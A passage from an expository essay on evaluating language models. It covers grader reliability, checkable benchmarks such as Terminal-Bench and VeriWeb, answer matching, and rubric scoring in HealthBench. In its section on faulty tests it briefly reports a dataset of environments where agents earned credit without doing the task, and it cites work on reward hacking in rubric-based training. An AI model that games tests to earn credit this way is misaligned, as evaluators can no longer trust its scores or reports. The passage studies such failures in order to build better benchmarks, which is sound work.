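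R* is also hard to use as a measurement because it depends on the mix of prompts. With eight businesses instead of two, there would be 32 slogans and 5 bits of uncertainty, of which the prompt would resolve 3, so R* would be 3/5, even though each prompt would still leave the same four options. Another difficulty is that the split between the gaps depends on a judgement that the formulas don't supply. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable and aesthetic judgement as subjective, but a reader's taste could be either, depending on whether anyone can ask the reader.

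Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly, and uses proxies to compare writing and mathematics benchmarks. The theory is more useful for identifying what kind of uncertainty a task contains than for measuring it.

The count of "different" answers can vary widely, as work on metaphors shows. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the responses on a two-dimensional map. They saw two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran three clustering methods on 2,150 responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, and found 4, 5 and at least 42 groups. They also collected 750 responses from newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The responses had as much variety as about six equally common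 answers (2.6 bits) when every comparison was counted, but about 1.9 (0.9 bits) among responses that committed to one metaphor.

Which answers count as equivalent directly affects a score. Suppose a benchmark stores one of four acceptable slogans for each prompt, chosen at random, and requires an exact match. A model that always writes an acceptable slogan will score 25% on average. With 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error from the choice of references alone is about 8.5 points. Majumdar proves that such noise keeps the correlation between two runs of a benchmark below 1, and recommends storing several acceptable references per item. The proof doesn't show that the noise is large, and the noise shrinks as the number of items grows.

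### Checking an answer and producing one

Wei's asymmetry, that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, does not hold for every task. Chandak and colleagues examine how it changes with how many of the possible outputs are correct. If only one is correct, anyone who can produce it can also check someone else's answer by comparing the two, so producing is at least as hard as checking.

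Producing a correct output gets easier as correct outputs (A) make up a larger share of possible outputs (S). Someone who generates outputs at random and can check them reliably needs S/A attempts on average to find a correct one. That is a million attempts if one output in a million is correct, and four if one in four is.

The difficulty of checking an answer depends on how complicated the boundary is between acceptable and unacceptable answers, and has no such simple relationship with the number of correct answers. "Write an odd number" has infinitely many correct answers, but a checker only has to look at the last digit. A request for two networks with different structures also has a huge number of correct answers, and anyone can meet it by drawing one network with three links and another with four. But the checker has to handle any pair, including two large networks with the same number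 of links. Chandak and colleagues call that check NP-hard, which would put it in a class of very difficult problems. Nobody has proved that it is NP-hard, but it is certainly much harder than counting links.

The checking method also matters. If the task is to draw a network in which the shortest route between two points has a given length, a program can measure the route directly. Comparing the drawing with a reference network would take more work and reject valid drawings that differ from it.

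Persuasive legal arguments resemble the pair of networks. Many different arguments could serve a client, so a model can produce a plausible one fairly easily. To check it, a lawyer may have to read every case it cites and search for important cases it left out.

Even among tasks with known answers, some are better suited to checking by a model. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a solver kept trying until the checker accepted a solution. If a solver is right 50% of the time, and 80% of the solutions the checker accepts are right, the gain is 30 percentage points. The gains were consistently higher on a group of mathematical and logical tasks. Models gained little from checking their own work on any benchmark.

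### How disagreement limits a score

Disagreement among human graders can lower the highest expected score on a benchmark. Suppose that on 10 of 100 tasks, one expert requires a firm recommendation and another requires leaving it out. If the evaluator sends each answer to one of them at random, even the best answer passes only half the time on those 10 tasks. The highest expected score is then 95%, even if every expert grades carefully.

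Disagreement also limits how well any automated grader can match the experts. Suppose each expert's rating is the sum of a true score and a random error. The reliability of the ratings, r, is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores:

r = V/(V + E)

V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. If the errors are independent, the ratings of two experts correlate at r = V/(V + E). A perfect grader always gives the true score, so its ratings have variance V. Its correlation with an expert is V/√(V(V + E)), which equals √r.

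If r is 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. A perfect grader would therefore agree with each expert more closely than the experts agree with each other, but its measured agreement would still be well below 1. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports reliabilities close to 0.5 for single human ratings of language models' interpretations. They range from 0.492 to 0.545, which puts the limit at 0.70 to 0.74.

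More raters raise the limit, because random errors partly cancel in an average. If one rating has reliability r, the average of n ratings has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.5, five raters give a reliability of 0.83 and a limit of 0.91, and 25 raters give a limit of 0.98. The improvement is larger when single ratings are very unreliable. For ratings of how safe streets look to pedestrians, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives limits of 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. Disagreement among raters doesn't fully explain every poor result. The model in that study reached a correlation of only 0.262 where the limit was 0.737.

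The limit is also different from human-level performance. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses the average ratings of 80 people who graded spoken language tests. For fluency, the average had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect grader could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it. One trained rater reached only about 0.62. An automated grader at 0.75 would beat that rater but remain well below the limit. Agreement between two people therefore understates the limit for a model that has to match an average. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that the gap widens as raters become noisier.

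These calculations all assume that errors are random and unrelated to the automated grader's own errors. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) derives a limit of about 0.30 from a reliability of 0.093, but warns that the figure depends on assumptions and is "not a universal ceiling". The amount of error may also vary between answers, and *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives an estimate of the limit that allows for this.

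High reliability is evidence that raters agree, but they may agree on the wrong standard, because the "true score" is only what a large pool of similar raters would give on average. If all the experts overrate long answers, that preference counts as part of the true score and can raise r. An automated grader that also favours length will then match the experts better than one that ignores it.

### When several verdicts are reasonable

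The simple model also assumes that each rater has one verdict in mind. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases in which a single rater finds more than one verdict reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. They trace it to items that are ambiguous because context is missing, and to properties, such as "toxic" or "helpful", that are vague because nobody has defined them fully.

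Most rating tasks make raters choose one answer, which hides whether they found more than one reasonable. Suppose 100 people have to say whether a comment is toxic, and 60 answer yes. Perhaps 60 are sure it is toxic and 40 are sure it isn't. Or perhaps 20 are sure it is toxic, and the other 80 find both answers reasonable and split evenly. The votes are identical, but 60% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer in the first case and 100% do in the second. A website that removes comments when at least 80% of raters find "toxic" reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

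Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal raters' underlying views only if raters are instructed what to do when more than one answer is reasonable. For example, an evaluator can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The evaluator can also ask for a response set, meaning every verdict the rater considers reasonable.

Whether raters must pick one label or can mark every label they find reasonable can affect which model an evaluator picks as a judge. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. However, the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the missing views by varying how often someone who rejected a label would also have found it reasonable. The 31% is therefore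 the largest gap they found under plausible assumptions, and the typical gap could be much smaller. Correcting the problem may require fairly few extra ratings, since rating about 100 items both ways recovered most of the benefit in their simulations.

Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement more directly. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they had 25 people rate each of 15 responses from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 verdicts on each of 10 pairs of responses per prompt. People often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their verdicts were split almost evenly across the options. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the same paper's evidence that models write alike, but their objections do not concern these human ratings.

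Language models' scores correlated less well with the average human rating when people disagreed strongly or when the responses were similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated for such responses, but some of the drop would occur even with a perfect grader. Suppose a single rating has an error variance of 1, so the average of 25 ratings has an error variance of 0.04. If the responses' true scores have a variance of 1, the reliability of the average (r) is 0.96 and the highest possible correlation with it is 0.98. If the responses are so similar that their true scores have a variance of only 0.04, r is 0.5 and the highest possible correlation falls to 0.71.

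Jiang and colleagues use the average rating to represent people's shared judgement, but an average can hide disagreement. A response that every rater scores 3 has the same average as one that half score 1 and half score 5. An evaluator can easily see the difference with 25 ratings per item, but with only three, which Jiang and colleagues describe as typical of existing datasets, a divided group can look unanimous by chance.

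## The case for keeping answers checkable

Some evaluators would exclude tasks on which graders disagree from benchmarks. They argue that if a score depends on who grades the answer, it can rise because the grader changed or because a developer learned what graders like. A software test gives the same result whoever runs it, and anyone who doubts the result can read the test. These evaluators would respond to a saturated benchmark with harder, longer and newer tasks that a fixed procedure can still grade.

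Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, argues for this approach from experience with Terminal-Bench, whose contributors built and reviewed hundreds of tasks. Bercovich would reject any task whose grading is subjective, such as "make this game more fun", and sets seven requirements:

- Verifiable: a program can check the result, and it almost never passes wrong work or fails correct work.
- Well specified: the description fully defines a correct outcome. If two experts each wrote a checker from it, any solution that passed one would pass the other.
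- Solvable: the author supplies a solution, or a convincing argument that one exists.
- Difficult: the task is hard for a good reason.
- Realistic and valuable: someone gets paid to do this work, in much the same way.
- Outcome-verified: the checker looks at the result and ignores the method.
- Robust: the task behaves the same over time and on any suitable hardware, so it can't depend on live websites.

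The fourth requirement is easy to fake. Bercovich complains that many authors start with a task that models can solve and delete words from the instructions until the models fail. Others set formatting traps, such as failing an agent for putting a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. One remedy is to add the disputed detail to the instructions and run the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent could guess that detail.

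### Harder questions and longer tasks

The most direct response to saturation is to have experts write harder tasks. Bercovich wants each task's writer to supply every step from the instructions to the answer, and a reviewer who could solve the task unaided. Models then attempt it in batches of five, and the writer reads the failures. If the models failed at something other than the part the writer called hard, the task needs changing. If several models give the same wrong answer, the task itself may be at fault.

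Some Terminal-Bench tasks took months to develop and well over forty hours of combined work by the author and reviewer. Bercovich thinks most benchmarks would improve if they had fewer but better tasks, though a benchmark with fewer tasks has a wider margin of error.

Evaluators can also make tasks longer by giving the model a working computer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version with 89 tasks: a written instruction, a container with the files and software, a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent can complete the task in any way it chooses, and when it finishes, the tests check the resulting state of the container.

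In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, they had an AI agent write a program that reads the software's internal state, such as a browser's history or the cells of a spreadsheet. Tasks have about seven checks on average. GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models they tested, earned 88.4% of the available credit but passed every check on only 68.3% of tasks.

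The team also compared these checks with a model judge given the agent's log and selected screenshots. On 120 completed tasks, the checks matched the human verdict 113 times, and the judge matched it 95 times. Some mistakes are almost invisible in a screenshot, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones.

That lead was smaller before the team corrected faulty checks. The original checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time, only 6 points more than the judge. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that code can't fully check, which are the ones where a judge would be most useful.

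### Keeping the items fresh

Memorised answers don't help a model solve new problems. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends creating new scientific problems by building them around an answer chosen in advance, changing a condition in a known problem so that the published solution no longer works, or drawing on papers too recent for anyone to have discussed them elsewhere. It also recommends problems whose difficulty can be adjusted, so that evaluators can see where a model starts to fail. In principle, evaluators could keep raising the difficulty as models improve.

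Bercovich warns that an author who plants an answer by generating data from a hypothesis may write a checker that accepts only that hypothesis, even when the data also support others.

Another approach is to ask about things that change. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 web research tasks, of which 57 explicitly depend on current information, such as prices. An answer memorised last year may now be wrong, so the checker compares each claim with the web page that the model cites. This breaks Bercovich's rule against live services, which can make a task impossible to complete. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of benchmarks, attributes 4.7% of recorded failures to broken tasks, including some that sent agents to dead search engines or pages that block automated visitors. It advises evaluators to replay a sample of tasks before release and to update tasks, environments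 and checkers together.

Fresh items also make scores harder to compare over time, because the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Evaluators can solve this by rerunning older models on the new items, if those models are still available.

### Matching a free answer to a reference

Multiple choice is easy to grade, but the options can give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In one MMLU-Pro question, nine options were in joules per kelvin and the correct one was just "0". These results show that the options contain clues, although a model that also sees the question may not rely on them.

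Their alternative is answer matching, which Artificial Analysis also uses for HLE-Diamond. The model writes its answer without seeing any options, and a second model compares it with a reference answer. In the study, the model's answer must contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", and numbers must be within 1% of the reference.

Chandak and colleagues first tested this on the hardest level of MATH, with answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B. A rule-based program determined which written answers were correct. The team then measured how well other methods agreed with that program, using Scott's π:

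π = (A − C)/(1 − C)

A is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. C equals the square of the graders' average pass rate plus the square of their average failure rate. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct, and a grader passes all 50 plus 30 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the truth on 70 answers, so A is 0.70. The grader's pass rate is 80% and the true rate is 50%, which average to 65%, so C is 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545. That makes π only 0.34, despite 70% agreement.

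| Method | Scott's π on MATH |
|---|---|
| Picking the option the model finds likeliest as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, matching to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, matching to a reference | 0.98 |

The two DeepSeek rows are the most informative comparison, because the same model graded the same answers with and without the reference, and the reference raised π from 0.72 to 0.98. The figure for multiple choice is harder to interpret. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the program disagreed, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer. But choosing an option and writing an answer are separate attempts, so some of the disagreement may be chance variation.

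No program can grade the written answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from four models on each benchmark by hand. They kept only the questions that still worked without answer options, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. The best models that compared responses with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Models that judged without a reference agreed less with the human grades, and multiple choice agreed least. More than 80% of the strongest judges' mistakes were wrong answers marked correct.

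The human graders also worked from the reference answers. The study therefore shows that models can replace people in comparing an answer with a reference answer. It doesn't test whether the reference answers are right, or whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving several answers or a vague one.

Removing the answer options also made GPQA Diamond harder. Accuracy fell by more than 20%, the best models scored about 60%, and some models changed places in the ranking. Chandak and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that look saturated can still measure progress when the options are removed. That was true of the models they tested in 2025, but current models may have closed much of the gap. The version without options has only 126 questions, so the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 9 points, compared with 7 for the full set.

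### Turning open-ended work into checkable tasks

Answer matching needs a question with a definite answer, so people who hold this view often rewrite tasks that lack one. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, rejects the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because the request provides no objective target. The replacement task asks the agent to build a working copy of a particular existing game instead of designing a new one, so that a program can compare the copy's maps, characters and events with the original's.

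*VeriWeb* (2025), a set of 302 web research tasks, has detailed rules for this kind of rewriting. Every answer must be objective and unique. Task authors limit the search to a defined group, such as the G20 countries, specify dates, units and exchange rates, and add a rule for breaking ties. Reviewers reject a task if it needs a subjective judgement that they can't convert into an objective standard.

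Suppose an investor wants a report on how Hong Kong's banks coped with rising interest rates and which one to buy. One of VeriWeb's finance tasks is close to a checkable version of this request, and an author could get there in five steps:

1. Limit the report to the ten largest licensed banks in Hong Kong, from 2022 to 2023.
2. Replace "coped best" with the largest rise in net interest margin, which is a bank's interest income minus its interest costs, as a share of its interest-earning assets.
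3. Specify the source of the figures, the rounding and what to do about a tie.
4. Ask for a fixed list of facts: the bank's name, its margin in each year, its stock code, the growth in its total assets and its chairman.
5. Divide the work into smaller questions with their own answers, so that a grader can see where the model went wrong.

VeriWeb's reference answer is Hang Seng Bank, whose margin rose from 1.75% to 2.30%.

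| Part of the investor's report | In the checkable version |
|---|---|
| Finding the banks' accounts | Kept |
| Extracting, calculating and comparing figures | Kept |
| Deciding which measure matters | The task's author decides |
| Explaining why the margins changed | Dropped |
| Weighing risks and recommending a bank | Dropped |
| Writing clearly for the investor | Dropped |

The dropped parts could change the conclusion. Hang Seng's total assets fell by 8.75% over the same period, so a good analyst might recommend a different bank.

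Even the remaining question is less definite than the rules require. VeriWeb's version asks about "Chinese banks listed in Hong Kong", but its worked solution starts from the ten largest licensed banks, which include the local arms of Standard Chartered and DBS. A model that followed the literal wording could examine a different group of banks and lose credit. Another task asks for the "highest-level" award that a film has won, without saying how to rank film awards. In both cases, the task author's judgement has replaced the grader's.

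A task can be made checkable without reducing it to one answer. One Mind2Web 2 task asks for several pieces of IKEA furniture within a budget, and many selections would qualify. The task rules forbid words such as "good" and "effective", and allow "cheapest" or "list all" only if the answer can be verified. They also exclude tasks that explicitly require complex reasoning, such as summarising a difficult research paper. For each task, the researchers wrote a tree of yes-or-no checks, with 50 nodes on average. Failing an essential check sets that branch's score to zero, while other checks earn partial credit.

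A language model does the individual checks. When the researchers reviewed 720 of its verdicts, they found seven errors, an accuracy of 99%. But those verdicts came from only 30 answers, so the errors could have affected the grading of up to seven answers.

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe a way to turn almost any prompt into a multiple-choice question that a simple program can check. They took about 20,000 prompts from datasets that pair a preferred response with a rejected one, put each pair in random order and asked a model to pick the better response. The method is for training. It raised the larger of two reasoning models' average score on seven open-ended benchmarks by 3.29 points over ordinary training with a reward model, which scores responses automatically.

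If this format were used as a test, the score would still depend on taste, because the key records somebody's earlier preference. It would also measure whether a model can recognise a good response rather than write one. In early experiments, models trained only on these choices began writing much shorter responses, and Zhang and colleagues had to add some ordinary reward-model training to prevent this.

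### When the tests are wrong

An automatic test can give wrong results if its code is faulty. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) cites dozens of invalid tasks in τ-Bench, a test of agents that use software tools, though a later version corrected them. Tests can also pass bad work. Bercovich cites a dataset, compiled with colleagues, of 331 environments in which an agent can earn credit without doing the task, along with 3,632 examples of agents exploiting them.

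Bercovich replies that tests often reject valid solutions because the author wrote them around one particular solution, which the author can fix. To find these cases, the author can run many agents and study the different approaches they take. The author can also add the intended method to the instructions for a trial run. If an agent follows that method and still fails, the tests are suspect. After closing a loophole, the author should run the reference solution again, because the fix may have made the task impossible.

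The strongest part of this reply is that a fault in a test can be reproduced. Once someone finds it, they can correct it and rescore every model, which is much harder with a human grader's unstated preferences. Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that such repairs work. In 450 trial runs, they traced 76 disagreements between the checks and a model evaluator to faulty checks, and an automated process repaired 68 of them within three rounds.

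But the evaluators found those faults by comparing the checks with a model's judgement, and the comparison would miss any mistake the two shared. The process still involves judgement, although it is used while the evaluators are building the test, when people have time to examine it.

### What the selection leaves out

The other main objection is that choosing tasks because they are checkable narrows what a benchmark covers. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the multiple-choice questions suitable for answer matching, they lost more than half, including many in law, psychology and history. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks because code couldn't fully check them. One difficulty was telling whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joined the right two boxes. Mind2Web 2 argues that benchmarks requiring a single short answer depart from what people really ask, and *TerminalWorld*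 (2026) finds that tasks in command-line benchmarks often differ from developers' everyday work.

Bercovich answers by starting with real jobs. Most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were problems that contributors had faced at work, and the realism requirement would exclude a puzzle that no professional would recognise. Others accept the narrower coverage and make it explicit. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which tests agents that build their own software tools, counts a task towards its main score only if it has an expected output or a custom checker. It reports other tasks separately and gives no credit for an answer that is merely long or plausible. Readers then know exactly what the score covers, which is an advantage over a broader score that nobody can interpret.

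Defenders of checkable answers can also argue that a model that does well on checkable tasks will probably do well on related work, but that is an empirical question. Without evidence for it, starting from real jobs solves only part of the problem. Clients often don't know exactly what they want, and working it out is part of the job, yet a well-specified task has to settle it in advance. The investor's report lost its choice of measure, its explanation and its recommendation for the same reason. Adding more tasks of this kind would make the score more precise without testing any of those skills.

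## The case for grading against expert rubrics

An experienced analyst could describe much of what the investor's report on Hong Kong's banks should contain, even though nobody can write an answer key for it. The report should compare the banks on more than one measure, explain why their margins rose, name the main risk of buying the recommended bank and avoid presenting a forecast as a fact. Two reports that recommend different banks could both meet these criteria. Evaluators who favour rubrics would have experts write down such criteria, assign points to them and grade every model's answer against the same list.

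Proponents mainly argue that experts who disagree about whether a report is good may still agree about whether it names a particular risk. A rubric replaces one vague question with a dozen narrow ones. Experts also set the criteria once, before anyone has seen an answer, and a cheaper grader can then apply them to any number of models. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for rubric grading, points to two further advantages. With a rubric, unlike a single mark out of ten, evaluators can measure agreement on each criterion and find the unreliable ones, and developers can see which criteria a model fails.

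### How HealthBench produces a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with clinicians. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page. The physicians' rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria, by the count in National Law Review's *HealthBench* article, or roughly ten per conversation. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe how a conversation becomes a score:

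1. The conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply.
2. The rubric for that conversation gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe things the reply should do, and negative criteria describe things it should avoid.
3. A grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1, after comparing its verdicts with doctors' verdicts, as The Decoder reported.
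4. A program adds up the points for every criterion the reply meets, including the negative ones.
5. It divides the total by the sum of the positive points, which is the most a reply can earn.
6. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals, missing context or responding under uncertainty, and each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. A developer can therefore see that a model is accurate but tends to leave things out.

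Suppose a user writes that their father has had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes. A rubric might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance in the first two sentences | +10 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms to watch for while waiting | +5 | No |
| Advises against driving him to hospital | +3 | Yes |
| Suggests giving him someone else's heart medicine | −8 | Yes |

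The reply earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points out of a possible 18, or 28%. Without the advice about medicine, it would have earned 13 points, or 72%. The −8 doesn't count towards the possible total, so a reply earns no points for avoiding the mistake.

Other formulas give credit for avoided mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives one that awards points for each positive criterion a reply meets and each negative criterion it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the points, ignoring minus signs. The same reply would score 13/26, or 50%. An empty reply would score 8/26, or 31%, compared with zero on HealthBench.

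A harmful reply can receive a negative total score. Ravichandran and colleagues describe setting each negative score to zero before averaging. OpenAI probably sets only a negative final average to zero, since GPT-4o scored exactly 0.0 on the benchmark's hardest 1,000 conversations. If each negative score had counted as zero, GPT-4o would have had to earn almost no points across all 1,000 to get that result.

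### Scores on HealthBench and its successor

Those 1,000 conversations form HealthBench Hard, a subset that leading models handled badly. A second subset, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations, and its scores cover criteria that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI has published these scores, in per cent:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
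| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

Ravichandran and colleagues list Hard scores of 40% for GPT-5.1 and 42% for GPT-5.2, both below GPT-5's. In the Consensus column, even GPT-4o met most of the criteria that several doctors had validated, so much of the 35-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the full benchmark must come from criteria with less medical agreement behind them.

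In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. Each case has its own physician-written rubric, and scores are adjusted for the length of the reply (*InclusionMed*, 2026). About a third of the cases come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. Answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's Physician Leadership (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians.

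By September the best score was 63.4, by the model announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5, Claude Fable 5.1 58.1, Claude Opus 5 56.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1. If scores on individual cases have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 3.6 points, which is too large to rank the top three, though a paired comparison might separate them. OpenAI wrote the benchmark, tested the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 as the grader, so an independent run would be more convincing.

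### Partial credit or all-pass

Weighted scoring lets a good feature make up for a bad one. A reply about the chest pain that met all four criteria would score 10/18, or 56%, which looks mediocre rather than dangerous. All-pass scoring, which Surge AI uses for GDP.pdf, would fail it. This stricter rule seems right for work such as a prescription or a contract, where one serious mistake can make the whole document unusable.

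When an answer must meet every criterion to pass, small grading errors add up. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and the grader judges each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect answer passes only if the grader gets all 20 right, which happens about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). With equal weights and partial credit, the same answer would score 98% on average. For perfect answers to pass 95% of the time, the grader would have to be right on about 99.7% of criteria.

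These grading errors mostly hurt good answers. An answer with one real fault passes only if the grader misses that fault and judges the other 19 criteria correctly, which happens about 1.4% of the time. If the grader's errors cluster on a few confusing answers instead of being independent, a larger share of perfect answers will pass, up to 98%.

All-pass scores also depend on how finely an author divides the criteria. If a grader judges each criterion with 98% accuracy, a perfect answer passes 77% of the time with 13 criteria and 55% with 30. Two benchmarks that require the same content could therefore have quite different ceilings.

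An evaluator can compromise between the two rules. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 criteria, a threshold that physicians helped to set. Occasional grading errors make little difference to an answer well above that threshold. An evaluator could also apply the all-pass rule only to safety-critical criteria. With five such criteria and the same grader, a perfect answer would pass all five 90% of the time.

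### Narrow and broad criteria

A rubric's criteria can be specific to one task or apply to every task. General criteria take less work to write and allow direct comparisons, but they tend to be vague. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) used both kinds to assess AI co-clinician, an experimental system that talks to patients over video.

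Ten hospital doctors in training played patients in 20 scenarios. Across 120 consultations, they saw AI co-clinician, a version of it without its planning module, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime or an experienced primary care physician. After each consultation, the trainee playing the patient filled in two forms. The general form had 14 questions, such as how clearly the doctor explained things, each rated from 1 to 5. The case-specific form scored each item 0, 1 or 2 and described what earned each score.

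For ten scenarios, a second actor repeated the consultations. Shah and colleagues checked whether the two actors' scores put the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Values ranged from 0.545 to 0.915 on the case-specific form and from −0.063 to 0.862 on the general form. The lowest was for how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns.

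This supports narrow criteria, but the comparison overstates their advantage because the case-specific figures are for totals over several items, while each general figure is for a single question, and totals are usually more reliable. The typical difference was also smaller than the ranges suggest, with a median of 0.61 across the seven case-specific categories and 0.49 across the general questions. However, the most reproducible question on the general form was whether the doctor had asked about family history, which is about as concrete as a case-specific item.

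The AI system also looked closer to the physicians on the general form, where it trailed them by 11 points on differential diagnosis (the list of possible causes) and by 8 on the management plan. On the case-specific form, it trailed them by 20 points on spotting warning signs and by 19 on treatment. In a depression case, for example, it did not properly check for the risk of self-harm. The actors knew when they were talking to a human doctor, which may have affected the results on both forms.

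The wording of criteria matters too. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has a model write three to six yes-or-no criteria for questions about patients' records, under fairly strict rules. For example, a criterion should require the answer to give creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, not just mention creatinine. If the right conclusion is debatable, the criterion should test the reasoning. For safety-critical decisions, one criterion must check that the answer doesn't make a dangerous recommendation.

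Yes-or-no criteria lose some information, since an explanation can be partly clear. A scale keeps that information, but graders may use the same scale differently. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model judge on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels. It matched the label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels, though there it was usually within one level. Because only one criterion was yes-or-no, the test can't show that the format caused the difference.

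### Overlap and weights

Two criteria can count the same fault twice. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example from HealthBench Hard in which a patient with haemophilia has a bleed that won't stop. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user in the first two sentences to call for help, and subtracts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. It also awards 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor.

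The reply in the example mentioned fluids but did not tell the user to call for help or give a dose. It scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, which was rounded up to zero. Adding a call for help at the start would have raised the score to 17 out of 25, or 68%. Without the overlapping penalty, the same addition would have raised it from 28% to 68%. The rubric's author may have wanted this extra emphasis, but it is easy to create by accident.

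Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks*, show mathematically why overlap weakens a rubric. They treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two answers is better. If every vote tends to favour the better answer, and the noise is the same whichever answer that is, the chance of a wrong overall verdict satisfies

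P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ (w·μ)²/(wᵀΣw))

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. The limit on the error falls as the fraction grows. If m criteria have equal weights, equal strength and equal error variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the fraction is proportional to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Twenty criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as only about 1.9 criteria with independent errors.

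Shen and colleagues built a procedure around this result:

1. A model reads the task and eight sample answers and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones.
3. The procedure discards criteria that overlap with others, or that favour an answer from a weak model over one from a strong model.
4. It stops after 15 rejected proposals and sets weights that reduce the influence of correlated criteria.

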